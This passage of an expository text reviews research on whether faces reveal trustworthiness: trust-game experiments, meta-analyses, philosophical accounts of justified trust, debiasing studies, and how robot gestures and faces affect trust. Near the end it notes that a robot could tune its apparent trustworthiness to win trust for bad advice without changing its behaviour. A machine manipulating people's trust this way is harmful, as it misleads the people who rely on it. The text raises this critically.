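| Send or keep at random | 260 |
| What senders earned after seeing the faces | 257 |
| Never send | 310 |

The small gap between 257 and 260 francs arose because the senders sent money slightly too often, not because the faces misled them. They sent it in 54 per cent of rounds, and sending lost money on average. Someone who sent equally often but ignored the faces would have earned about 256 francs, so seeing 31 faces was worth about one franc in total. Knowing what receivers usually returned would have been worth more than 50 francs.

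The senders might have known more than their decisions revealed, because people sometimes send money they expect to lose when refusing seems insulting. In a second experiment, Jaeger and colleagues therefore asked 266 students to guess how much each of the same 31 receivers had returned, and paid them more for better guesses. The guesses were unrelated to the actual amounts, both for the 174 students who saw cropped faces and for the 92 who saw the whole picture, including hair. Neither the receiver's sex nor the student's made any difference.

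The first experiment had one contrary result. When senders rated each face for trustworthiness after the game, they gave very slightly higher ratings to receivers who had returned more. A conventional test found this link statistically significant, but the Bayes factor favoured no link by about 10 to 1, and the ratings in the second experiment did not show it.

### What 31 faces can show

Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that the students who judged the faces were young and all came from one university. The receivers came from the same university. The small number of receivers is a more serious limit. In the first experiment, students made 1,736 decisions about original photographs of only 31 people. The formula for the Bayes factor treats each decision as a separate observation, which makes the evidence about faces in general look stronger than it is. The second experiment added observers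 but no new faces.

If impressions and conduct were uncorrelated in a sample of 31 people, the correlation in the wider population could still be anywhere between about −0.35 and 0.35. The Zurich experiments therefore count strongly against the idea that people are good at judging trustworthiness from faces, but they can't rule out a weak connection. Finding one requires many more faces than any of these studies used.

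### The two estimates from the meta-analysis

*Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2021) reports two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Both found modest but statistically significant accuracy. Their correlations, 0.14 and 0.27, measure different kinds of accuracy.

Researchers correlate how trustworthy people's faces looked to observers with how trustworthy those people were. The correlation was 0.14, which when squared means that about 2 per cent of the variation in people's conduct is associated with how trustworthy they looked.

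The second effect, 0.27, concerns whether the people judging the faces do better than chance. An effect of this kind can be large because observers beat chance consistently, even if only slightly, so it doesn't show that one observer is twice as accurate as the group. If everyone in a study were right 52 or 53 per cent of the time, the evidence that they were better than chance could be overwhelming, even though none of them would be much use as a judge of character.

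The choice of photographs can produce the same result by chance. If the honest-looking people in a set of thirty happen to be more honest than the others, hundreds of observers who share the same impressions will all do well. For a lender judging a stranger by her face, 0.14 is the more relevant figure.

Observers also judged aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness more accurately than honesty, criminality, agreeableness and financial reciprocity, which includes returning money in a trust game. So the kinds of trustworthiness that matter most to a lender are among those that faces reveal least.

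Foo and colleagues conclude that the accuracy they found is unlikely to be useful in practice. They also say that most of the studies come from Western countries and that many report their methods unclearly. In a later review, Sutherland and Young (2022) say that impressions from faces are of limited accuracy at best and that everyday reliance on them is a problem.

### What a correlation of 0.14 is worth

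A correlation is hard to use when deciding whether to lend someone money, but it can be converted into a likelihood ratio. Assume that looks and conduct follow a bivariate normal distribution, which means that each has a bell-shaped distribution and that one rises steadily with the other, with some scatter. Call a face trustworthy-looking if it looks more trustworthy than the median face, and call a person trustworthy if she is more trustworthy than the median person. The chance that someone with a trustworthy-looking face is trustworthy is then:

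chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With r = 0.14, arcsin(r) is about 0.1405 radians. Dividing by π and adding 0.5 gives a chance of 54.5 per cent, close to the 55 per cent success rate in the studies that found accuracy. The two camps therefore disagree about whether people are right 50 or 55 per cent of the time.

Because the calculation divides both looks and conduct at the median, 54.5 per cent of trustworthy people and 45.5 per cent of untrustworthy people have trustworthy-looking faces. A trustworthy-looking face therefore has a likelihood ratio of 54.5 divided by 45.5, or about 1.2, and an untrustworthy-looking face has a ratio of about 0.84.

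Such a face is about as informative as the weak cue described earlier. In the simple trust game, that cue could change the right decision only if the sender already put the chance of honesty between about 63 and 71 per cent. If the sender started at 50 per cent, a face could make trusting the right decision only if the correlation were above 0.5.

Unusually trustworthy-looking faces are somewhat stronger evidence. A face two standard deviations above average looks more trustworthy than about 98 per cent of faces, but the chance that its owner is more trustworthy than the median person is only 61 per cent. Seeing such a face therefore multiplies even odds by less than 1.6. A single repayment in the earlier loan example multiplied the odds by 1.9, though the repayment rates in that example were invented.

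These figures probably overstate any one observer's accuracy, because they apply a correlation based on averaged impressions to a single person's impression. Averaging largely cancels out individual errors. For this reason, Collova, Sutherland and colleagues (2020), in *Adults' facial impressions of children's niceness, but not shyness, show modest accuracy*, call individual accuracy the stricter test.

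Oosterhof and Todorov's figures suggest how much less accurate one person's impression might be than the average of many people's. Ratings by any two of their observers correlated at only about 0.13. If people agreed as little about real faces, and only the shared part of their impressions was informative, a correlation of 0.14 for the average of 29 people would fall to about 0.06 for one of them. That person would be right less than 52 per cent of the time. The true figure for one observer judging real faces may lie between 52 and 54.5 per cent.

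### Why looks and conduct might be connected

Collova and colleagues describe two possible explanations for a weak connection between looking trustworthy and being trustworthy, if there is one. Faces might contain valid signals of character, which would be useful enough for people to evolve an ability to read them. The connection could also be a self-fulfilling prophecy. If people treat a girl with an honest face as honest, they will give her more responsibility, and she may become more honest as a result. Suspicion could have a similar effect, since a boy whom everyone distrusts has less to lose by cheating.

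The evolutionary explanation has to account for imitation, since cheats would also gain from having honest faces. The self-fulfilling prophecy avoids this problem because it assumes that a person's face shapes their character. But an honest face may also make someone less honest, because people who are trusted on sight have more opportunities to cheat. If both effects occur, they would partly cancel out, which could leave a correlation close to zero between looking honest and being honest.

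If impressions come from overgeneralisation, as Oosterhof and Todorov think, looks need not be connected with conduct at all.

Collova and colleagues collected five everyday photographs of each of 86 children aged 4 to 11, because the same person can look trustworthy in one picture and untrustworthy in another. Adults who had never met the children rated how nice they looked, and the researchers compared these ratings with parents' reports of the children's behaviour. The impressions of niceness were modestly accurate, and this held across different pictures of the same child. In a second study, impressions of shyness were not accurate.

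Using several pictures improves on most earlier work because it shows that the result did not depend on a single photograph. But parents supplied both the pictures and the reports. Parents who think their child is delightful may choose pictures in which he is smiling, which would link looks to reported niceness even if looks were unrelated to how the child behaves when his parents aren't watching.

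### Photographs and brief meetings

People usually see a stranger move and speak before they have to decide whether to trust them. *Can we detect cooperators by looking at their face?* (Bonnefon, De Neys and Hopfensitz, 2017) reviews experiments that used anything from passport-style pictures to long conversations. In these experiments, people detected cooperators with small but significant accuracy when they had met the other players or watched them on video, and had more difficulty when they had only pictures.

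In a 1993 experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 99 people met in groups of three and talked for 30 minutes before playing a prisoner's dilemma with each other. They could discuss the game and make promises, but the promises weren't binding. Sparks and colleagues combined this experiment with five similar ones, in which the conversations lasted 10 to 30 minutes. Across all six, the odds that a participant predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for a partner who went on to cooperate as for one who defected. This estimate is quite uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3.6.

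If participants were equally good at recognising cooperators and defectors, an odds ratio of 2.19 would mean that they were right about 60 per cent of the time and that each prediction had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. But they predicted cooperation too often, so a prediction of cooperation was weaker evidence than this and a prediction of defection was stronger evidence. Half an hour's conversation seems to be better evidence than a photograph, but a sender who starts at even odds would still not have enough evidence to justify sending her money in the simple trust game.

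The results varied a lot. In the first of Sparks and colleagues' own studies, participants did no better than chance, but in the third the odds ratio was 4. The first study had the largest groups, so its participants may have learned less about each partner. The figures leave out anyone who openly promised to defect. Every partner believed those promises, so including these cases would have made people look more accurate.

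Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, tested whether people can predict who will cooperate in a game after a conversation in which nobody knew the game was coming. They had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes, then announced a prisoner's dilemma and paid the students for correctly guessing what the others would do. About two thirds of the decisions were to cooperate, but the students could not predict which ones.

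The researchers also showed videos of the conversations to other people. Those who knew about the game before watching did no better than chance. Those who learned of it afterwards came closer to beating chance, but were significantly accurate only about members of the opposite sex. This one positive result is weak evidence because there were so many comparisons. Crossed arms, leaning back and touching the hands or face did not predict defection either. David DeSteno and colleagues had found that these gestures together did predict it, and had also tested them on a robot.

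One reason for the difference may be that people who know about a game talk about it. A listener who hears a promise can judge how sincere it sounds, which is easier than guessing how someone will treat money from a chat about courses and hometowns. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeSteno's participants did not know about their game either. Those who had talked face to face still predicted each other's choices better than those who had used a text chat, so seeing and hearing a partner seems to have helped them.

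People also don't treat everyone alike. Manson and colleagues found that students cooperated more with attractive partners. Students with more callous and manipulative personalities cooperated less with partners who had often interrupted them. If the same woman cooperates with one partner and defects against another, an observer can't tell from her face alone which she will do.

Impressions from a photograph may differ from those formed in person. Lee, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Judgements Made From Facial Photographs Predict Those Made In-Person?*, used data from a speed-dating study in which nearly 700 students rated one another after talking for three minutes. Other people rated the same students from photographs alone. For attractiveness, the photograph ratings accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in partners' ratings. For kindness, the closest of the eleven traits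 to trustworthiness, the two sets of ratings did not match significantly for either sex.

Lee and colleagues did not test whose judgments were right, and people on a date may notice different things from people looking at a photograph. But their result makes it risky to apply conclusions about photographs to meetings. A lender who talks to a borrower for three minutes may end up with an opinion that depends little on her face. That helps him if his new opinion is based on what she says about her debts, but not if it is based on how much he enjoys her company.

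### Is a belief based on a face justified?

Suppose a lender believes that a stranger will repay him because she has an honest face. Reliabilists would ask how often beliefs formed this way are true. If half the strangers he meets are honest, such beliefs are true between 50 and 55 per cent of the time, which is far too low to count as reliable. His belief is therefore unjustified, however sure he feels and even if she repays him.

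In a village where 95 out of 100 borrowers repay, however, nearly everyone the lender accepts will repay, and most of the beliefs he forms by looking at faces will be true. A simple version of reliabilism implies that these beliefs are justified, even though he would have been right about as often if he had judged people by their shoe size. Reliabilists can avoid this result by asking whether the process helps to tell honest people from dishonest ones, which looking at faces barely does.

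Internalists would ask what reasons are available to him. He can say that she looks honest, but whether this is a good reason depends on what he knows about faces. If most of his honest-looking borrowers have repaid him, he may sincerely think that faces are informative. Some internalists would then consider his trust justified, even though that belief is false. A more demanding internalist would point out that he has never lent to people who looked dishonest, so he has nothing to compare his successes with.

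If he then reads about the Zurich experiments, even the more lenient internalists should change their verdict, because he now has reason to doubt that looks are connected with repayment. He can't ignore this just because the stranger still looks honest to him. Reliabilists should keep the same verdict, because his way of judging people was just as unreliable before he read about the experiments.

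Fricker doesn't require someone to argue for their impression of a face, but she does require the impression to be well trained, and people get little of the feedback that would train them to judge faces. A lender can't check whether the people he turns away would have repaid him, whereas a wine taster can read the label after guessing the grape.

Both sides could accept a more modest belief. If the lender thinks that 60 per cent of strangers repay, a trustworthy-looking face with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 justifies raising his estimate to 64 per cent. An internalist who knows the research can defend that figure, and a reliabilist can agree that such estimates would be about right on average. People who trust a face are usually much surer than that. Acting only on his strongest impressions would not help the lender, because confident predictions in the Zurich experiments were no more accurate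 than the others.

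## What people do when they have both a face and a record

A lender who knows that a borrower has repaid her last five loans has little reason to judge her by her face. Past conduct is usually much stronger evidence of honesty than a face, which is weak evidence at best. But the lender can't avoid seeing her face when they meet, and he may not be able to ignore the impression it gives him.

### A face beside a record

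Constantin Rezlescu and three colleagues measured the influence of both face and record in *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games*. They first tested the face alone, using twenty computer-generated faces, each in a trustworthy-looking and an untrustworthy-looking version from Oosterhof and Todorov's model. Fifteen people played one round of a trust game with each version, in which they could send their partner any part of 100 virtual pounds. On average, they sent trustworthy-looking partners 61.91 pounds, 42 per cent more than the 43.69 they sent untrustworthy-looking ones.

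The partners were not real, but to make the game convincing, the experimenters photographed each participant, turned the photograph into a computer-generated face and pretended to upload it for the other players. They confirmed in interviews afterwards that every participant had believed the partners were real.

A thousand virtual pounds were worth only £1, so participants might not have thought hard about their decisions. In another experiment, twenty people could send up to £5 in each round and knew that one round, chosen at random, would determine their bonus. They still sent 40 per cent more to trustworthy-looking partners (£2.80) than to untrustworthy-looking ones (£2.00).

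In another experiment, 52 new participants saw a record beside each face. It was a grid of nine blue squares that supposedly showed how much that partner had returned in nine earlier games, with darker squares for larger returns. Participants sent an average of 67.39 pounds to partners with good records and 20.65 to partners with bad ones. They sent 45.2 pounds to trustworthy-looking partners and 42.4 to untrustworthy-looking ones, so the premium for a trustworthy face had shrunk to 6 per cent.

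A person's track record made a difference of nearly 47 pounds in decisions about whom to trust, while their face made a difference of less than 3 pounds. Live Science's *Looks Overshadow Reputation When Deciding Who To Trust* wrongly reported that track record doesn't affect these decisions.

In some rounds, participants saw only a record. Compared with these rounds, a trustworthy-looking face added 1.57 pounds and an untrustworthy-looking one took away 1.83. The effect of looks did not differ significantly between partners with good and bad records, although an experiment of this size could have missed a moderate difference.

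Rezlescu and colleagues think that a rational player would ignore the face once she had the record. That is true if the face adds no information to the record. But if it adds a little, a small adjustment, such as 3 pounds in 100, is reasonable. So the experiment doesn't prove that people give faces too much weight when they also have a clear record.

### Information that does not displace the face

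Other kinds of information seem to do less to offset the influence of a face. *Explaining the persistent influence of facial cues in social decision-making* (Jaeger, Evans and colleagues, 2019) reports six studies with 2,732 people that varied how much a partner stood to gain by betraying the sender's trust. The size of this gain predicts what partners do, and most people seem to know it. *Facial discrimination* (Jaeger, 2020) reports that 78.6 per cent of participants in the first study preferred seeing the partner's payoffs to seeing a photograph.

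Yet when people saw both, the face made them attend less to the payoffs, while the payoffs did not reduce the effect of the face. People also used faces faster than payoffs. When they decided intuitively, they relied less on payoffs but no less on faces. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that people rely on faces because faces are easy to use, not because people consider faces especially informative.

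Two experiments in *Social versus nonsocial visual cues of trustworthiness uniquely influence trust related behavior* suggest that faces have an advantage partly because people notice them. Faces affected initial decisions to trust more than subtle visual cues about non-human partners did, but the difference disappeared when the researchers made those cues more obvious.

In *Are Rich People Perceived as More Trustworthy?* (Qi, Li and Du, 2018), students in China saw each partner's photograph and either nationality or monthly income, and could send the partner up to 10 yuan. Partners from richer countries received no more than those from poorer ones. Partners with high incomes received 5.19 yuan and those with low incomes 4.89, a difference about a quarter as large as the one between trustworthy-looking and untrustworthy-looking faces. But the students had to rate each face for trustworthiness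 just before deciding, which probably drew their attention to the face.

| What senders saw besides the face | Sent to trustworthy-looking partners | Sent to untrustworthy-looking partners | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (out of 100 virtual pounds) | 61.9 | 43.7 | 42 per cent |
| Past returns (out of 100 virtual pounds) | 45.2 | 42.4 | 6 per cent |
| Nationality (out of 10 yuan) | 5.64 | 4.14 | 36 per cent |
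| Monthly income (out of 10 yuan) | 5.65 | 4.43 | 28 per cent |

These experiments differ too much to compare exactly, but one explanation would fit them all. Payoffs, nationality and income describe a partner's situation but not her character, so people judge her character from her face. When they know how she has behaved in the past, they have better evidence of her character and less reason to rely on her face.

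### Learning from repeated play

People often build up a record themselves by dealing with the same person many times. A simple model treats the first impression as an estimate of how likely a partner is to return money, and corrects it after each round:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the partner returned the money and 0 if she kept it, and a is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. Suppose a sender's initial estimate is 70 per cent for a trustworthy-looking partner and 40 per cent for an untrustworthy-looking one, and a is 0.2. If both partners behave identically, the gap between the estimates shrinks by a fifth each round, to about 10 points after five rounds and about 1 point after fifteen.

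In 2010, Luke Chang and colleagues compared models of trust with people's decisions in a repeated trust game. They concluded that trust is a belief about how likely a partner is to reciprocate, and that people base it on the partner's face at first and then revise it with experience. Rezlescu and colleagues reported that a partner's looks made no significant difference overall across fifteen rounds, but that partners who returned money still received more if they looked trustworthy.

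The simple model doesn't predict this, because a head start should help cheats as well as cooperators. Players may have given honest-looking partners more credit for good behaviour, or they may have sent cheats so little that looks could hardly make a difference.

Other studies of repeated play also find that people respond to how their partner behaves. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) combined 404 results from 68 studies with over 8,000 participants, and its findings suggest that the partner's behaviour influences how trust develops. In *Trust or Distrust*, Zhou, Hu and Wang (2023) found that when a partner's expression conflicted with her behaviour, participants relied on her current behaviour.

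Experience can also reduce a bias against a whole group. In *Ethnic discrimination unlearned*, participants saw pictures of White Dutch and Moroccan men and played repeatedly with them. In both groups, fair partners returned money in 75 per cent of rounds and unfair partners in 25 per cent. This experience reduced participants' ethnic bias in whom they trusted.

People who keep no written record of someone's behaviour also depend on their memory of it. *Memory and metamemory for social interactions* (Mieth, Schaper and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier findings that people remember a cheat's behaviour better if he looked trustworthy, because it surprised them. But the players in the paper's prisoner's dilemma game expected to remember a partner's behaviour better when it matched the partner's face. A lender may therefore not write down the name of a cheat who looked untrustworthy, because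 he expects to remember him.

### Courts and online lenders

Outside the laboratory, people rarely have a record as clear as nine blue squares. A review by Olivola and two colleagues (2014) lists politics, law, business and the military among the fields in which facial appearance predicts important outcomes. Showing that appearance caused those outcomes is harder.

In a 2015 study, John Paul Wilson and Nicholas Rule collected ratings of how trustworthy the faces of 742 convicted murderers in Florida looked. Some of the murderers had been sentenced to death and others to life imprisonment. Those sentenced to death looked less trustworthy to the raters.

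The courts may have been responding to something other than faces. A death sentence is more likely for an especially brutal murder, and people who commit such murders might also look more hostile. If a photograph was taken after the trial, the sentence itself could have affected the prisoner's expression. Wilson and Rule therefore also studied people whom courts later exonerated, and found the same pattern. An innocent man's face can't reflect the brutality of a crime he didn't commit. But there are far fewer exonerated people to study, and witnesses might have been more willing to accuse a man of a brutal crime if he looked capable of it, in which case his face would still have harmed him, but before the sentencing.

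In *Can we reduce facial biases?*, Jaeger, Todorov and colleagues (2020) wrote ten fictitious small claims cases, including one in which the plaintiff wanted compensation for a damaged stereo. Each case file included a summary of the evidence and photographs of both parties, one of whom looked trustworthy and the other untrustworthy. To isolate the effect of the faces, the researchers changed which faces went with which cases. Across three studies, participants who received no special instructions ruled against 54.5 per cent of untrustworthy-looking defendants and 47.7 per cent of trustworthy-looking ones.

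This difference of about 7 percentage points is probably larger than most defendants would experience. The researchers chose faces from the extremes, exaggerated them, and always paired a trustworthy-looking defendant with an untrustworthy-looking plaintiff. The participants were also online volunteers paid a few dollars, not judges. But in a 1991 study of real small claims cases, Leslie Zebrowitz and Susan McDonald found that baby-faced defendants lost less often when the plaintiff accused them of intentional wrongdoing, though not when the accusation was negligence.

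In the best-known lending study, Jefferson Duarte, Stephan Siegel and Lance Young (2012) used photographs from an American website where people lend money to one another. Borrowers who looked more trustworthy were more likely to get a loan, even though lenders could also see financial information about them. These borrowers also had better credit scores and defaulted less often.

The lower default rate among these borrowers suggests that the photographs contained useful information. If honest faces had merely fooled lenders, these borrowers should have defaulted more often than others on similar terms. That information may not have been in the face, since, as Rezlescu and colleagues point out, the pictures often showed more than that. A borrower who poses in a suit in front of a tidy house may be more careful with money, whatever his face looks like. Looks may also have affected character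 through a self-fulfilling prophecy, as Slepian and Ames (2016) propose.

### Warnings, delays and training

Jaeger and colleagues used their fictitious court cases to test several ways of reducing the influence of faces. In one study with 979 people, some participants first read a short text explaining that impressions from faces are often inaccurate and lead to unfair treatment. Others read the text and also tried to pick out the convicted felon in each of ten pairs of photographs. The researchers then told them all that they had been right only four times, whatever their answers. A control group read about the geography of Scotland.

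The warnings slightly weakened people's belief that faces reveal personality. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 3.80 in the control group, 3.59 after the text and 3.50 after the text and the test. But the warnings had no clear effect on the bias in verdicts. The gap in verdicts between untrustworthy-looking and trustworthy-looking defendants was 7.8 percentage points in the control group, 11.3 after the text and 6.7 after both, and the differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

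The warnings may have been too weak. They lowered belief in face-reading by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the correlation between that belief and how much people relied on faces was 0.20. Even if the belief caused the reliance, the warnings should have reduced reliance by only about 0.04 standard deviations, which this study had little chance of detecting. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if people completely stopped believing in face-reading.

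In another study, 975 people judged the same cases. Some gave a provisional verdict before seeing any photographs and could revise it afterwards. The researchers expected most people to keep their first verdict, and about 90 per cent of verdicts stayed the same. But people revised 15.4 per cent of the verdicts that went against the impression from the faces and only 3.1 per cent of those that agreed with it. The gap between untrustworthy-looking and trustworthy-looking defendants was 18.4 percentage points in this group, compared with 5.4 in the control group. When participants also had to think for at least 30 seconds before their first verdict, the gap was 16.8 points.

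Jaeger and colleagues suggest that people may have given the photographs more weight because they were the only new information. Someone who is invited to reconsider and then shown two faces may reasonably assume that the faces are relevant. An employer who reads applications without photographs and then meets the candidates could give their faces more weight for the same reason. Leaving out photographs altogether would prevent this, but many decisions require people to meet.

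Training has had better results. In 2021, Kao-Wei Chua and Jonathan Freeman tried to break the association between looks and character by repeatedly pairing trustworthy-looking faces with bad behaviour and untrustworthy-looking ones with good behaviour. Afterwards, people's judgements depended less on facial appearance. Youngki Hong, Chua and Freeman later applied such training to photographs of real prisoners. Trained participants' judgements predicted who had received a death sentence less strongly than untrained participants' judgements did. The training also reduced the effect of faces on sentencing decisions when participants had relevant information about the case.

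These trials suggest that changing an association works better than telling people it is false, which fits Over and Cook's view that people learn such associations. But if training goes too far in making untrustworthy-looking people seem kind, it replaces one unreliable rule with another. Hong and colleagues used only White men's faces. A lender would also need the effect to last well beyond the training session.

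### Why the feeling remains

Warnings can give someone a good reason to abandon a belief without changing how a face strikes him. To explain how they give him that reason, philosophers distinguish two ways new evidence can count against a belief. A lender might think a stranger is honest because she looks honest. If he then learns that she has defaulted on three loans, he has evidence that his belief is false. If he learns instead that honest-looking people repay no more often than others, he loses his reason for the belief, even though he has no new evidence about her. John Pollock called this second kind of evidence an undercutting defeater.

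In Pollock's standard example, someone sees an object that looks red and reasonably believes that it is red, until she learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The object still looks red and may be red, but a white object would look the same under that lamp, so how the object looks no longer supports her belief.

An honest-looking face works the same way if its likelihood ratio is 1. Suppose the lender thinks 60 per cent of strangers repay, but raises his estimate for this stranger to 75 per cent because she has an honest face. Once he learns that faces are uninformative, he should go back to 60 per cent. Going below 60 would be another mistake, because he has learned nothing bad about her. If he has since seen her repay two loans, he should still give that evidence full weight.

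Someone judging a stranger may not know how much of his confidence came from her face. He can switch off a red lamp to see an object's usual color, but he can't look at the stranger without seeing her face. The influence of mood is easier to remove. Dunn and Schweitzer's students could attribute their anger to the film once a message prompted them to. An impression from a face still seems to be about the person, even to someone who knows that faces are poor evidence of trustworthiness.

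If trust is partly a feeling, as Karen Jones argues, the lender may still trust the stranger somewhat after losing his reason to do so. The feeling is involuntary, so he is hardly to blame for it. But he can choose whether to lend, and a feeling he knows is uninformative doesn't justify the loan.

### Testimonial injustice and humble trust

Faces also affect whether people believe what someone tells them. Marini, Paglieri and colleagues (2022), in *Facial impression of trustworthiness biases statement credibility unless suppressed by facemask*, showed 159 Italians 48 faces, each with a statement that was hard to check from memory, such as the claim that the left lung is larger than the right. Participants had ten seconds to decide whether each statement was true. When they could see the whole face, they accepted 56 per cent of statements paired with trustworthy-looking faces and 46 per cent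 of those paired with untrustworthy-looking ones. When surgical masks covered the lower half of the faces, the faces' apparent trustworthiness made no significant difference.

Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. One of her main examples is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of rape. The jurors convict him, and Fricker thinks they also wrong him by not treating him as someone who can know things and tell others about them.

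A hearer can wrongly doubt a speaker without committing this kind of injustice. Fricker describes a hearer who disbelieves an honest man because he avoids her eyes and hesitates, when he is only shy. If these are usually signs of insincerity, her mistake is innocent. Doubting someone because of the shape of his face is harder to excuse, since the evidence linking face shape to insincerity is so weak, but most people who do it have never seen that evidence.

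Fricker is mainly concerned with prejudices about social groups, which affect people in many parts of their lives. People with untrustworthy-looking faces are not a social group in the usual sense, but others judge them by their faces in many settings, including courtrooms and job interviews, so the harm can accumulate in a similar way. If a face looks untrustworthy partly because of the observer's racial prejudice, distrusting the person for it is also an injustice of the kind Fricker has in mind.

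Her remedy is a virtue she calls testimonial justice. A hearer who suspects that prejudice has lowered her opinion of a speaker should raise it to what it would have been without the prejudice. If she can't tell how large the correction should be, she can suspend judgement or look for more evidence.

Jason D'Cruz recommends something similar for trust in general, which he calls humble trust. People who practise it are sceptical of their own feelings of trust and distrust, curious about who might respond well to being trusted, and committed to not distrusting those who would. D'Cruz argues that philosophers have focused too much on the risks of trusting and too little on those of distrusting. Distrusting an honest person insults and excludes her, and may give her less reason to be trustworthy in future.

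One objection is that people can overcorrect. Suppose the evidence about a stranger supports a 60 per cent chance of honesty, but prejudice lowers a sender's estimate to 50. He suspects this, overestimates his prejudice and settles on 70. In the simple trust game, where the threshold is two thirds, he will send money he should have kept. The White participants who rated Black faces as more trustworthy than White ones may also have overcorrected.

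The objection is strongest against raising trust by a fixed amount for everyone the truster might be prejudiced against, because swindlers in that group would benefit too. A lender with the curiosity D'Cruz describes could be more careful and make a small loan to someone he would otherwise turn away. This gives him a chance to find out whether his distrust was mistaken, and he loses little if it wasn't.

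Humble trust allows some people to be less trusting than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes privileged people's misplaced distrust of oppressed people from the distrust that oppressed people may have good reason to feel. Someone whom a bank has repeatedly treated unfairly can be sceptical about her own feelings and still take the bank's record into account.

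## How the appearance and manner of machines affect trust

The designer of a robot or chatbot can freely choose its appearance and manner and give them to every copy, whereas people can't choose their own faces and a swindler has to practise before he seems sincere. If people respond to a machine's appearance and manner as they do to a person's, a designer can make the machine seem more trustworthy without changing how it will behave.

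### Gestures on a robot

In 2012, David DeSteno and colleagues published two experiments. They first looked for gestures that go with selfish behaviour in people, then had a robot called Nexi make those gestures in the second experiment.

In the first experiment, 86 students in Boston talked to a stranger for five minutes, either face to face or by typing messages. They learned only afterwards that they would play a game with the same person. Each player had four tokens, worth $1 each if he kept them and $2 each to his partner if he gave them away. If both players gave away all their tokens, each left with $8. If one kept all his tokens and the other gave all of his away, the first left with $12 and the second with nothing.

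Both groups gave away about the same amount, but students who had met face to face were about 37 per cent more accurate in predicting what their partner would give, though the statistical evidence for this difference was borderline. The researchers then counted twelve kinds of gesture in films of the face-to-face conversations. Four of these gestures together predicted how much a student would give, though none did alone. Students who more often touched their hands, touched their faces, crossed their arms and leaned away gave fewer tokens, and their partners gave them fewer too.

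This is weak evidence that the gestures reveal selfishness. The researchers chose the four gestures partly by checking which ones went with small gifts in the same data. Twelve gestures can form 495 sets of four, so one could easily fit by chance. Manson and colleagues later found that these gestures did not predict who would defect. Scientific American's *Psychologists Uncover Hidden Signals of Trust* also points out that the students had no reason to deceive each other while they talked, because they didn't yet know about the game; someone planning to cheat could keep his arms uncrossed.

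The second experiment is better evidence of how observers respond. An actor who crosses her arms on cue may change other things about her behaviour without noticing, but a robot makes only the movements its operators choose. Sixty-four people talked to Nexi for ten minutes, unaware that two people were controlling it from another room. One operator spoke for Nexi, using scripted answers, and didn't know which gestures it was making. The other moved its body. With 31 participants, Nexi made each of the four gestures between one and three times. With the other 33, it made ordinary conversational gestures instead, with a similar amount of movement overall.

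Participants who saw the four gestures rated Nexi about 0.74 points less trustworthy on a seven-point scale, although they liked it just as much. People who trusted Nexi less also expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer. Each one-point drop in trust went with a gift about 0.2 tokens smaller, so the gestures reduced gifts by only about a seventh of a token through lower trust, and they had no significant effect on gifts in any other way. The link between trust ratings and gifts is only a correlation, because the experimenters could randomly assign gestures but not opinions of Nexi.

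Random assignment also made the gestures uninformative about how Nexi would play (their likelihood ratio was 1), but people still used them to judge whether to trust the robot.

Some of the same researchers then tried to measure trust from gestures automatically. In *Computationally modeling interpersonal trust*, Lee, Knox and colleagues (2013) used films of 56 pairs of students to build a computer model that predicts how many tokens someone will give. The model was more accurate than the students' own predictions about their partners. However, 20 of the pairs came from the earlier research that had identified the four gestures, so the test was not entirely independent.

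Lee and colleagues want robots to use such models as feedback. A robot would estimate how much a person trusts it and adjust its behaviour until trust reached the desired level. They have in mind helpful robots, such as ones that teach children or assist nurses, but the method would work just as well for a robot that gives bad advice, because the robot could reach that level by changing only how trustworthy it seems.

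Experience may limit how long such cues work. In *An Immersive Investment Game to Study Human-Robot Trust*, a robot that used nonverbal signals received more "energy cells" from players than one that used very few. The difference appeared in the first scene, before any robot had disappointed the players. The analysis covered only 29 people because it excluded players who had invested in a particular alternating pattern.

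### Changing a robot's face

Furhat is a robot head with an animated face projected onto a translucent mask from behind, so a researcher can change its features in seconds. Babyish features make people look trustworthy to many observers. In *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness of a Social Robot*, Barrow and Moore (2025) used a Furhat to test whether such features do the same for a robot. They made eight faces by combining large or small eyes, round or narrow eyes, and thin or thick eyebrows.

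They recruited 32 people at the University of Sheffield, with an average age of 25, who sat opposite the robot and saw all eight faces. For each face, participants rated five statements, such as "I can trust the robot", on a seven-point scale. They also decided how many tokens to send in a trust game, without ever finding out what the robot returned. These are the average ratings, combining thin and thick eyebrows:

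| | Round eyes | Narrow eyes |
|---|---|---|
| **Large eyes** | 4.15 | 3.94 |
| **Small eyes** | 4.47 | 3.56 |

Participants rated the robot as more trustworthy when it had round eyes, and they also sent it more tokens. Large and small eyes received almost the same ratings overall, although Barrow and Moore say in their abstract that size mattered too. Size affected ratings only in combination with shape, and it had no significant effect on the number of tokens sent.

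Large round eyes did not earn the most trust, even though they are the most babyish. Participants described them as "very intense" or "alien in appearance". Thin eyebrows received slightly higher ratings than thick ones, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The published figures suggest that the analysis treated the 256 ratings as coming from 256 different people, although each person rated all eight faces. Accounting for this would probably have made the analysis more sensitive, so eyebrows may still matter.

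The instructions presented the eight faces as a series of partners, but participants could see that one robot was displaying them all. Because only the face changed, some participants may have guessed that the experiment was about faces and adjusted their answers. Barrow and Moore also warn that the result might not hold in other countries, because eye shape varies between populations. A designer who chooses round eyes because people in Sheffield trust them may be copying local ideas about whose eyes look normal.

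### Robots that look almost human

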